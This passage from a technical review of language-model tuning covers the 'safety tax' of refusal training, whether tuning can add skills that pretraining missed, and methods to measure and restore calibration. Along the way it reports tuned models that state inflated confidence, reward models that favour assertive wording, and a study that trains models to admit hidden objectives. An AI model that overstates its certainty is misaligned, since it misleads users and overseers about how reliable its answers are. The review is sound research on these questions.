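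They conclude that the distance between the data and the model's own style causes the loss. The results fit this, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that rigid repetition in the data causes it. DirectRefusal repeats one short thought, and R1-ACT puts every response through the same three steps. These two datasets did the most damage and gained the most from rewriting. STAR-1 has more varied reasoning, did less damage and gained only 3 points. Rewriting makes the text more varied as well as closer to the model's style, so either change could explain the gains. The model may learn from a thousand near-identical examples to think briefly about everything, much as Gemma may have learned to answer GSM8K problems too quickly.

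Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from missing or unreadable answers rather than worse reasoning. After training on R1-ACT, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give about 10%. It must often have given no readable answer, perhaps because it refused or reached the 5,000-token limit. Other models also scored low in this evaluation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 19.2% on MATH-500, although Cai and colleagues measured the same model at 49.8%. Counting refusals and unfinished answers would show how much of the safety tax remains when the model does answer.

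A developer may not need much of this data, since Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively. Accuracy fell as the amount of original data grew, so using fewer examples is an obvious way to limit the loss. Mixing worked mathematics problems into the safety data might also help, for the same reason that pretraining text helped InstructGPT.

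*SAVeR²* (2026) instead uses a short supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning on examples selected for moderate difficulty, with rewards that a program can verify. In the second stage, the model learns from responses it wrote itself, which should keep the training text close to its style without any rewriting.

The evidence does not support the trustworthiness survey's definition of the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a different kind of safety training, which fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to admit to hidden objectives when asked. The model's scores did not change significantly on GPQA, AIME 2025 or 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. AIME has too few problems to reveal a small loss, but a fall as large as the one after DirectRefusal would have been obvious.

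### Whether tuning can supply what pretraining left out

All these choices rely on skills the base model already has. Allen-Zhu (2025) argues in *Physics of Language Models* that models often lack even simple reasoning skills at the end of pretraining, and that tuning comes too late to teach those skills.

He pretrained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 or 2 trillion tokens of web text, then tested them on a two-hop question written as seven short sentences. Three sentences give people's birth years, three more each match another person to one of the first three by birth year, and the last is a question about the birth year of one of these other people. The prompt contains all the facts, so a model cannot fail for lack of knowledge. Choosing at random among the three years gives 33% accuracy.

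Nearly all the models stayed within 5 points of that. The largest Transformer models reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage. Without unrelated text, all the models scored at least 99% on the one-hop version, in which the prompt states the person's birth year directly.

Allen-Zhu tested only base models, so his argument against adding the skill later relies on his earlier experiments. In one, he pretrained a model on mathematics solutions that contained no mistakes, then tried to teach it to correct errors. LoRA didn't work, and full fine-tuning worked only when it lasted about as long as pretraining. He counts fine-tuning of that length as continued pretraining. He recommends adding simple reasoning examples to pretraining data, starting early.

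Allen-Zhu's two-hop result is a weaker argument against tuning than it appears, because the model has to complete a sentence with the year and has no room to write down whose birth year to look up. A tuned model could write "She was born in the same year as Tom" and then look up Tom's birth year, the one-hop task that base models do almost perfectly. His earlier work supports this, since he found that models struggled with simple operations on memorised facts unless they first wrote the facts down.

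Hassid and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion by tuning models that had no pretraining. They compared these with models given the same tuning after brief pretraining on 10 billion tokens of general text, and with tuned versions of Qwen's published base models, which were pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. They tuned separate models for mathematics and programming. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on four mathematics competitions and on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems.

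| Model size and test | No pretraining | 10 billion tokens | 18 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, mathematics | 27.1% | 39.2% | 47.9% |
| 7 billion, programming | 44.4% | 52.3% | 58.7% |
| 14 billion, mathematics | 29.0% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| 14 billion, programming | 51.0% | 53.9% | 60.3% |

The 14-billion-parameter model without pretraining solved half of the programming problems. Pretraining a model of that size on ten billion tokens of general text, less than a thousandth of what Qwen was pretrained on, closed most of the remaining gap in mathematics. The text was not chosen for mathematics or code, so Hassid and colleagues suspect that it helped by teaching basic language and giving the weights a better starting point.

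These results show that tuning can supply skills that pretraining left out. They are compatible with Allen-Zhu's experiments, because adding a skill took a very large amount of training in both studies. A run of 100 billion tokens is longer than some pretraining runs of a few years ago, and Allen-Zhu would probably call it continued pretraining, so the disagreement is mostly about where pretraining ends. Neither study gives a developer with a few thousand examples much reason to expect to add a skill that the base model lacks entirely.

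The skills that Hassid and colleagues added were also narrow, since training on mathematics did not carry over to programming. They acknowledge that competition problems need little world knowledge. A model without pretraining could identify the river that runs through Mozart's birthplace only if the tuning data included both where he was born and which river runs through that city, so their result probably does not extend to multi-hop questions.

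## How to measure what tuning does to calibration

A tester can measure how tuning affects calibration by comparing confidence with correctness in the base and tuned models, but the result depends heavily on what counts as confidence.

### Calculating the error

To find the expected calibration error, the tester sorts *N* answers into groups by confidence, usually ten groups of equal width, and calculates

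ECE = Σ (*n*_m / *N*) × |acc_m − conf_m|,

where *n*_m is the number of answers in group *m*, acc_m is the share of them that are right, and conf_m is their average confidence. Here is an example with 100 answers in three groups:

| Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
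| 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.09. No group is underconfident, so the ECE equals the model's average confidence (0.81) minus its accuracy (0.72). The formula drops the sign of each gap, so the tester should also report average confidence and accuracy.

A low ECE does not guarantee that the confidence scores are useful. If the model had given all 100 answers a confidence of 0.72, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would not help anyone find the 28 wrong answers. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) warn in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that this can happen whenever tuning squeezes confidence into a narrow range.

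A second measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), captures what the first one misses. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The answers in the table score 0.62 if we treat confidence as equal within each group. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so a model that gave every right answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98 would score 1 despite being badly overconfident.

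Small benchmarks inflate ECE, because chance alone moves each group's accuracy away from its confidence. With ten groups of ten answers, a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of about 0.1.

### Three kinds of confidence

Researchers use the word "confidence" for at least three quantities:

- **Token probability** is the probability that the model assigns to the text of its answer. On a multiple-choice test, this is the probability of the letter. For a longer answer, researchers often take the geometric mean over its tokens.
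- **Agreement among sampled answers** is the share of samples that reach the most common answer. If seven of ten solutions to a word problem end in 21, the confidence in 21 is 0.7, however differently the solutions are worded.
- **Stated confidence** is what the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is, such as "90%" or "fairly high".

Token probability takes little compute to obtain, but it often saturates near 1 in tuned models. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini returned a probability of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions. Token probability is also a poor measure of confidence after a chain of thought, because once a model has written "96 − 75 = 21", the final "21" is nearly certain whether or not the earlier steps were right.

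Agreement among samples reflects the whole solution, but measuring it takes many samples. Lowering the temperature raises agreement by making the samples more alike. The tester should therefore sample both models at the same temperature, preferably 1, which leaves their probabilities unchanged.

### Why accuracy can rise while calibration falls

The first well-known case of tuning harming calibration appeared in OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which plots accuracy against the probability the model assigned to each answer letter on a subset of MMLU. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but the match was clearly worse after tuning. GPT-4's average exam score hardly changed after RLHF, so the loss of calibration did not come from a loss of ability.

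A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and nothing in the question shows which case applies. A model trained to predict text gives A a probability *q* that maximises

0.6 ln *q* + 0.4 ln(1 − *q*).

The maximum is at *q* = 0.6, so the model samples A 60% of the time and is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Its confidence in A is 0.6, which is how often A is right.

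A model trained only for reward, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, earns on average

0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*.

Accuracy keeps rising until *q* = 1, when the model always gives answer A and is right 60% of the time. Accuracy has then risen by 8 points, but the model's confidence is 1.0 and its ECE is 0.4.

The second model has learned nothing new about the questions. Greedy decoding from the first model would also give A every time and be right 60% of the time, but the model would still assign A a probability of 0.6. After reward training, the probability of A still describes how often the model will give that answer, but it no longer matches how often the answer is right.

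A penalty for drifting from the original model makes the change smaller. A penalty strength of 0.25 would raise the probability of A to 77%, according to the reweighting formula for reinforcement learning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that, in practice, reward training can put much of a model's probability on a single output.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found a similar narrowing when prompts told models which distribution to sample from. In all three families tested, the tuned model's output was further from the target than the base model's, by an average of 0.15 for Llama, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The base models did not sample reliably either. Mistral's developers say its tuned model had supervised training without RLHF, so training on a reward cannot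 be the only cause.

### Why pretraining produces calibration

Pretraining does not reward a model for judging its own accuracy, but Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models' calibration follows from minimising the prediction loss.

Suppose a model answers a set of questions that each have two possible answers. It gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7, summed over all wordings, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The average loss per question is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 on every question would reduce the loss to 0.673. Long training on the prediction loss should already have made such an easy improvement.

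Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They only conjecture, with partial proofs, that pretraining finds these adjustments. A model writes one token at a time, so to make an answer less likely it has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards. It can do that only if it can already predict how likely it is to reach each answer.

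That is plausible when the model is asked for the capital of France, but much less so for a word problem that it solves by writing out eight steps, because the steps determine the answer. The theory therefore predicts calibration in base models that answer directly, but makes no such prediction for chains of thought. It also makes none for models trained by RLHF, DPO or RLVR, because these methods optimise something other than the prediction loss.

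### Direct answers and chains of thought

To test these predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues compared base and instruct models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, prompting each for a single word or phrase, a full sentence or a chain of thought. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two sets of factual questions, and they used chain-of-thought prompts only for mathematics. Every prompt included five solved examples. For each question, they drew 50 samples at a temperature of 1, used agreement among the samples as the model's confidence, and checked whether the most common answer was right.

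| | Direct answer (word or sentence) | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Well calibrated, with few exceptions | Underconfident |
| Instruct | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on harder mathematics |

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated even with fewer than a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

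The base models were underconfident because their majorities were weak. If 30 of 50 solutions give the answer 21 and the other 20 give various other numbers, the confidence is 0.6. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, so its accuracy was far above 0.6. Underconfidence is less dangerous than overconfidence, since a user who accepts the most common answer will be right more often than the confidence score indicates.

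Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism. They used LoRA to train copies of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, how often the original model would reach each answer. Where these predictions were accurate, the model was well calibrated. The predictions were poor for chain-of-thought answers, as the theory requires.

A comparison of training stages used three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised instruction tuning, and one with DPO added. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits the theory, because DPO replaces the prediction loss that supervised training keeps.

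The result comes from one series of models. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised training can significantly degrade calibration, and suggests that fine-tuning makes a model's internal representations of different prompts too similar. The two findings are compatible, because the theory guarantees calibration only on data like the training data. A model that imitates an expert's confident answers may be well calibrated about what the expert would write, but overconfident about facts that the expert knew and the model does not.

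### What this means for multi-step tasks

A base model that writes out its steps on a multi-step task may not be well calibrated, so testers need to measure its calibration as well as the tuned model's. Testing both models on direct answers would show a clearer loss of calibration from tuning, but would be a poor measure of their calibration in normal use.

Müller and colleagues measured calibration on longer solutions, using 685,000 responses that up to 20 models gave to mathematics and science questions. In most model families, instruction tuning pushed nearly all the probability onto one answer letter. Stated confidence was no better, since instruct models chose from a few high scores whether they were right or wrong. Only agreement among ten samples was well calibrated, including for instruct models that wrote out their reasoning.

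That last result is more favourable to tuned models than Nakkiran and colleagues' finding. Part of the reason may be that Müller and colleagues summarise their plots by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across groups. A model that was right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time when its confidence was 70%, 80% and 90% would have a perfect correlation but be 20 points overconfident throughout. Müller and colleagues also describe the plots as well aligned, though, so this measure is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Another possible reason is that, on multiple-choice questions, they had the model judge each option separately instead of choosing one.

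Among models trained to reason at length, the answer probabilities of gpt-oss and Magistral collapsed as in ordinary instruct models, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 stayed about as well calibrated as base models or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but the models' developers have not published enough detail to test it.

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that training on long reasoning improved the calibration of stated confidence. They ran three related 32-billion-parameter models five times on 60 AIME problems. The table adds the average confidence implied by their figures, which equals accuracy plus ECE if a model is never underconfident.

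| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 9.7% | 0.752 | 85% | 0.695 |
| R1-Distill (supervised on reasoning) | 65.7% | 0.240 | 90% | 0.813 |
| Skywork-OR1 (RLVR after that) | 51.3% | 0.183 | 70% | 0.928 |

The instruct model was right on about one problem in ten while stating an average confidence of about 85%. Supervised training on reasoning cut the ECE by two thirds by raising accuracy, not by lowering confidence. RLVR seems to have lowered the stated confidence as well, though in the 14-billion-parameter models the implied confidence stayed near 80% and the ECE fell because accuracy rose. The rise in AUROC is better evidence of improvement, since it means that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

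The improvement did not extend to recalling facts. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the ECE was 0.623 for the instruct model, 0.702 after supervised training on reasoning and 0.624 after RLVR. Calibration on mathematics is therefore a poor guide to calibration on multi-hop questions, where wrong answers often start with a wrong fact.

### Separating tuning from the chat template

People use tuned models through a chat template, so the template itself could cause some of the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs of models on MMLU, running each tuned model with and without its template. It measured confidence as the probability of the answer letter.

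| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no template | ECE, tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
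| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points. Adding the template raised accuracy by a further 1.1 points and ECE by 2.7 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that tuning is the main cause of the rise in ECE.

The averages hide large differences between models. The two 4-billion-parameter models account for two thirds of the total increase in calibration error from tuning. In the two Llama models, the template added about as much error as tuning did. Tuned Gemma 3 4B came close to the worst possible result. It was wrong on 42% of the questions and had an ECE of 0.42, so it must have been almost fully confident in nearly every answer.

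The paper says its ECE covers the confidence in all four options, but a fully confident model with Gemma's accuracy would score only 0.21 that way. The published values fit the more common method, which uses only the confidence in the chosen answer. Readers need to check which method each study used before comparing ECE scores across studies.

Asking the models to state their confidence did not help. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed them each of the four options in turn and asked for a percentage. The ECE averaged 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models with the template. Three quarters of the options were wrong, so a model that gave every option 100% would have an ECE of 0.75. The tuned models' average is not far from that, which suggests that they tended to rate whichever option they were shown as correct.

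The models' confidence in the same answer was 18 percentage points higher on average when it appeared in the assistant's turn, as if it were their own, than when it appeared in the user's turn. The chat template can therefore raise confidence without changing the evidence for the answer.

### Wrong answers given with high confidence

Anyone who plans to check only the doubtful answers needs to know how often a model is wrong when it seems certain, which an average such as ECE does not show. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted these errors on 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. It took one greedy answer to each question and used the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities as the confidence. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, is the share of answers at 95% confidence or above that were wrong. Each cell gives the base model's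 value first, then the tuned model's.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Wrong answers at ≥95% confidence | Share wrong at ≥95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% |
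| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% |

Tuning multiplied confident errors by 10 to 35. This is partly because the tuned models gave two to four times as many answers at that confidence, many of them right. The last column adjusts for the number of answers. A calibrated model should be wrong on at most 5% of answers at that confidence. All the base models met that standard, and none of the tuned models did.

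The grading program was right about nearly all the confident errors. Two people checked 500 without knowing which model had produced them, and confirmed 493 as false.

Confident errors change in the same direction throughout, but the exact multiples are less certain because the baseline counts differ between tables. For Qwen3-8B, confident errors rise from 50 to 1,768 in the main table but from 92 to 924 in the test of chat templates, a factor of 10 instead of 35. The Mistral base model has 97 confident errors in one table and 63 in another. The appendix also gives 1,615 for an "unaligned base model", though that number probably belongs to the tuned model that a later experiment started from. Another appendix table shows the tuned models being more accurate than their base versions, which contradicts the main table.

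Huang and colleagues also conclude that the template matters much less than the change in the model's parameters. Their own counts do not support this for every model:

| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Without the template, only 15% of the increase remained for Llama and 34% for Qwen. The prompts also differed in that the base models saw two solved examples, while the tuned models without a template saw none. The lack of examples might have led the tuned models to write longer answers, which lowers this kind of confidence.

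Answer length has distorted this measure before. In a different series based on Mistral-7B, supervised tuning appeared to cut confident errors from 186 to 13. The tuned model had begun answering in sentences of about ten tokens, and its uncertainty about ordinary words such as "the" pulled the average probability below the 95% threshold. At a threshold of 80%, the tuned model made slightly more confident errors than the base model.

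Answers stayed equally short throughout the Tülu 3 series, which started from Llama 3.1 8B, so its stages are easier to compare:

| Stage | Wrong answers at ≥95% confidence | Share wrong at ≥95% |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% |
| Instruction tuning | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 12% |
| RLVR | 852 | 13% |

Confident errors increased most with DPO, but they increased at every stage, including the supervised one. This differs from Nakkiran and colleagues' result for Mistral-7B, perhaps because they measured agreement among samples instead of token probability.

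Agreement between repeated answers also became a less useful sign of correctness after tuning in Huang and colleagues' experiments. They used variation in the answers' meanings to tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones, barely better than chance. When they drew ten new answers to questions that tuned models had got wrong with high confidence, 68% of the errors recurred unchanged. The drop in AUROC may be overstated. Similar scores in the appendix, from 0.52 to 0.54, cover only answers with at least 95% confidence, among which there is little variation to measure. If the 0.51 comes from the same selection, it is weak evidence about tuned models' answers in general.

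All the questions ask for a single fact, so the study does not measure multi-step reasoning, but it does suggest how overconfidence could compound. If the model is at least 95% confident of each of the two facts a two-hop question needs, a user might expect both to be right at least 90% of the time. At tuned Mistral-7B's actual error rate, both would be right only 57% of the time if errors are independent.

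### Where the confidence appears inside the model

Huang and colleagues also looked for the layers where a confident error forms. They used the logit lens, which shows the token the model would rank highest if it stopped at an earlier layer. In Mistral-7B, the two leading tokens had nearly equal scores through about the first 85% of the layers. In the last few layers, the gap grew to more than 4 points, which makes the leading token about 55 times as likely as the runner-up.

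This pattern does not show what tuning changed. Huang and colleagues selected only answers that ended with at least 95% confidence, which guaranteed a large gap at the last layer. The gap also grew in much the same way for right and wrong answers, in both the base and tuned models.

In a more informative test, they trained simple classifiers to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones using the model's internal state. At layer 31 of 32, the classifier's AUROC was 0.81 for the base model and 0.80 for a version trained with ten passes of DPO. The tuned model's internal state still contained information about whether the answer was right, even though its output probabilities no longer reflected it well.

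### Proposed causes of overconfidence

Reward models may favour confident wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of a response and a low score (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score. This is reasonable for good responses, since low confidence in a right answer is a mistake, but the preference was the same for responses that judges had rejected. When a good response had a low score and a bad one had a high score, the reward models preferred the bad response much more often than they did without the scores.

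Language models trained with such rewards should learn to sound certain, and Leng and colleagues found that they did. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, models with only supervised tuning stated a range of confidence scores, while versions trained further by RLHF or DPO stated mostly high ones. Such rewards explain a model's stated confidence better than they explain its token probabilities. Ordinary preference data rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so any effect during normal training probably comes from assertive language.

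Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, instead propose that poor calibration comes from preference collapse, in which preference tuning concentrates probability on the favoured answer and neglects alternatives that could also be right. DPO had the worst calibration of the methods they compared on four-option questions.

The form of DPO's loss shows how this could happen. For one comparison, the loss is −ln σ(*z*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) and *z* grows as training raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If the data contained many judgements of the same pair, and 60% of them favoured A, the average loss would be lowest at σ(*z*) = 0.6, a modest shift. But a dataset with only one judgement of each pair records only that A won. A larger *z* then always lowers the loss, so no finite *z* minimises it.

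Huang and colleagues make the same point about the missing limit, and their stress test supports it. When they extended DPO on Mistral-7B from one pass through the data to eight, confident errors rose from 1,630 to 2,409 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%.

For RLVR, the reward itself is a likely cause, as in the example with answers A and B. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that RLVR makes models overconfident in wrong answers, and argue mathematically that updates towards higher accuracy conflict with updates towards lower calibration error. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also says that rewarding correctness does not produce calibration. In Zeng and colleagues' results on AIME, however, stated confidence became more informative after RLVR.

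Scoring rules can also encourage guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance, and developers who train for high scores will favour models that guess.

Zeng and colleagues' counts only partly fit this. On two sets of factual questions, the 32-billion-parameter instruct model declined to answer 2,492 times. After supervised training on another model's reasoning, it declined 76 times, and after RLVR, 63 times. Most of the drop came during the supervised stage, which did not reward guessing, so a model can also stop admitting ignorance by imitating examples that rarely include such admissions.

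## How to restore calibration after tuning

The ways to restore calibration depend on how much access someone has to the model. Someone using a chatbot on a website can change only the prompt. Some interfaces also return output probabilities, an open-weight model gives access to its parameters, and a developer can change the training. Researchers have tested several of these remedies only on questions that don't require written reasoning.

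| Access needed | Remedy | Answers used to test calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Presenting the answer as the user's | Multiple choice, single facts, grade-school mathematics |
| Prompts | Agreement among samples | Single facts, worked solutions in mathematics and science |
| Output probabilities | Temperature scaling | Multiple choice |
| Weights | Merging the base and tuned models | Multiple choice, including reasoning tasks answered without working |
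| Training | Bounded preference tuning | Single facts |
| Training | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Multiple choice, single facts |
| Training | Rewards for accurate stated confidence | Multi-hop questions, mathematics, code |

### With prompts only

Tuned models are more confident in an answer that appears in their own turn than in the same answer in the user's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues turn this bias into a remedy:

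1. Get an answer from the model in the usual way.
2. Start a new conversation, and put the question and the answer together in the user's message.
3. Ask how confident the model is that the answer is correct.

They compared asking about an answer in the user's turn with asking about one in the assistant's turn, using three measures of confidence. For one of these, P(True), they asked the model whether the answer was correct and used the probability of the word "true", which requires access to output probabilities. The table shows how much ECE fell when they moved the answer to the user's turn. The first two columns are averages over six open-weight models.

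| Confidence measure | MMLU | GSM8K | GPT-5.2 on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Stated percentage | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high" | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The published improvement of "up to 26%" is the average for the worded scale on MMLU, and it probably overstates the benefit in normal use. The MMLU test asked about each of the four options, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and anything that lowers confidence in every answer would appear to improve calibration. The models also remained overconfident. With the answers in the user's turn, their confidence in the four options still added up to between 135% and 243%, depending on the measure, when only one option could be right.

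In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported that RLHF-tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Later results limit the case for asking models how confident they are. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked tuned models to judge every MMLU option through the chat template, P(True), which is taken from the model's probabilities, had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) at 0.29, compared with 0.50 for the worded scale and 0.61 for stated percentages.

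Models trained to reason also tend to overstate their confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and most of the wrong answers came with high confidence scores.

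Sampling several answers and measuring their agreement takes more computation, but it did better on multi-step work in tests by Müller and colleagues. Nakkiran and colleagues found this method overconfident on harder mathematics, so a user should first check it on problems with known answers.

None of these methods deals well with the errors a model makes with near certainty. Huang and colleagues, who counted such errors in base and tuned models, tried five defences on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model answered 324 of 4,422 factual questions wrongly with at least 95% confidence.

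| Defence | Confident errors removed | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for caution | 5.6% | 65.2% |
| Asking the model to correct itself | 4.9% | 81.4% |
| Vote among ten samples | 6.8% | 97.4% |
| DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of middle and late layers | 8.3% | 97.1% |
| Rejecting answers with uncertain token probabilities | 4.8% | 97.0% |

The last two need more than prompts. Rejecting uncertain answers removed 4.8% of the confident errors but also 3% of the right answers, which is only slightly better than discarding answers at random. Self-correction was far more harmful on Llama 3.1 8B, where only 1.9% of the right answers were still right after the second turn.

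### With output probabilities

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence after it has chosen an answer. It raises each answer's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results, as the temperature setting does in sampling, but leaves the answer unchanged. The tester picks the *T* that gives the lowest prediction loss on questions with known answers. A *T* above 1 lowers the model's confidence.

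Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.95 and the only alternative 0.05, but is right 73% of the time on such questions. With *T* = 3, the ratio between the two probabilities falls from 19 to its cube root, about 2.7, and the model's confidence falls to 73%. The preferred answer is still more probable, because raising two positive numbers to the same positive power never changes which is larger. Temperature scaling therefore can't correct a wrong answer. With two options, it also keeps the questions in the same order of confidence, so AUROC doesn't change.

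A temperature that suits one task can make another worse. Suppose that on a second task, when the same model is 95% confident, it is right 90% of the time. It is then 5 points overconfident, and a temperature of 3 would make it 17 points underconfident.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, measured this on four preference-tuned models. They fitted one temperature on Alpaca, the set of general instructions, and another on questions from the same multiple-choice collection as the test. These are the ECE scores:

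| Model | No scaling | Fitted on Alpaca | Fitted on matching questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu) | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The temperature fitted on matching data worked well for all four models, but the one fitted on Alpaca made calibration worse for two of them. Alpaca's open instructions differ greatly from multiple-choice questions, so a temperature fitted on one multiple-choice test might transfer better to another.

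Temperature scaling takes little compute and works well for a fixed task with labelled questions, such as sorting insurance claims into categories. It is harder to apply to a worked solution, because rescaling the probability of the final number would not account for uncertainty about an earlier step.

### With the model's weights

Anyone who has both the base and the tuned model can blend them. For each parameter *w*, the merged model takes

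*w* = (1 − λ) *w*_base + λ *w*_tuned.

At λ = 0 the merged model is the base model, and at λ = 1 it is the tuned one. If a parameter is 0.20 in the base model and 0.30 in the tuned model, it becomes 0.29 at λ = 0.9. Merging requires no training and can run without a GPU. In 2024, Lin and colleagues averaged the weights of pretrained and RLHF-tuned models in this way to recover lost abilities, but did not measure calibration.

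Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, 2025) did measure it. Their main results use a version of the formula that follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line, but the choice of path made little difference. The table shows their results for Gemma 3 12B. The first two score columns are for MMLU-Pro, and the safety score is from a toxic language test, where higher is better.

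| λ | Accuracy | ECE | Hardest MATH problems | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 16.3% | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 43.0% | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 55.1% | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 55.8% | 77.1% | 86.4 |

Tuning lowered this model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 2.6 points and removed nearly all its calibration. An equal blend of the tuned and untuned models halved the expected calibration error (ECE) and was more accurate than either. Hu and colleagues call such blends "sweet spots", but this one scored 13 points lower than the tuned model on the hardest MATH problems and followed instructions much less reliably, so it would be a poor choice for multi-step work.

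The calibration result was better for Llama 3.1 8B. On BigBenchHard, the merge at λ = 0.9 had an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.198 for the tuned model, while accuracy barely changed (51.0% versus 50.7%). But the merge again did worse on other tests. Instruction following dropped from 73.0% to 39.2%, and the score on the hardest MATH problems fell from 19.9% to 15.3%.

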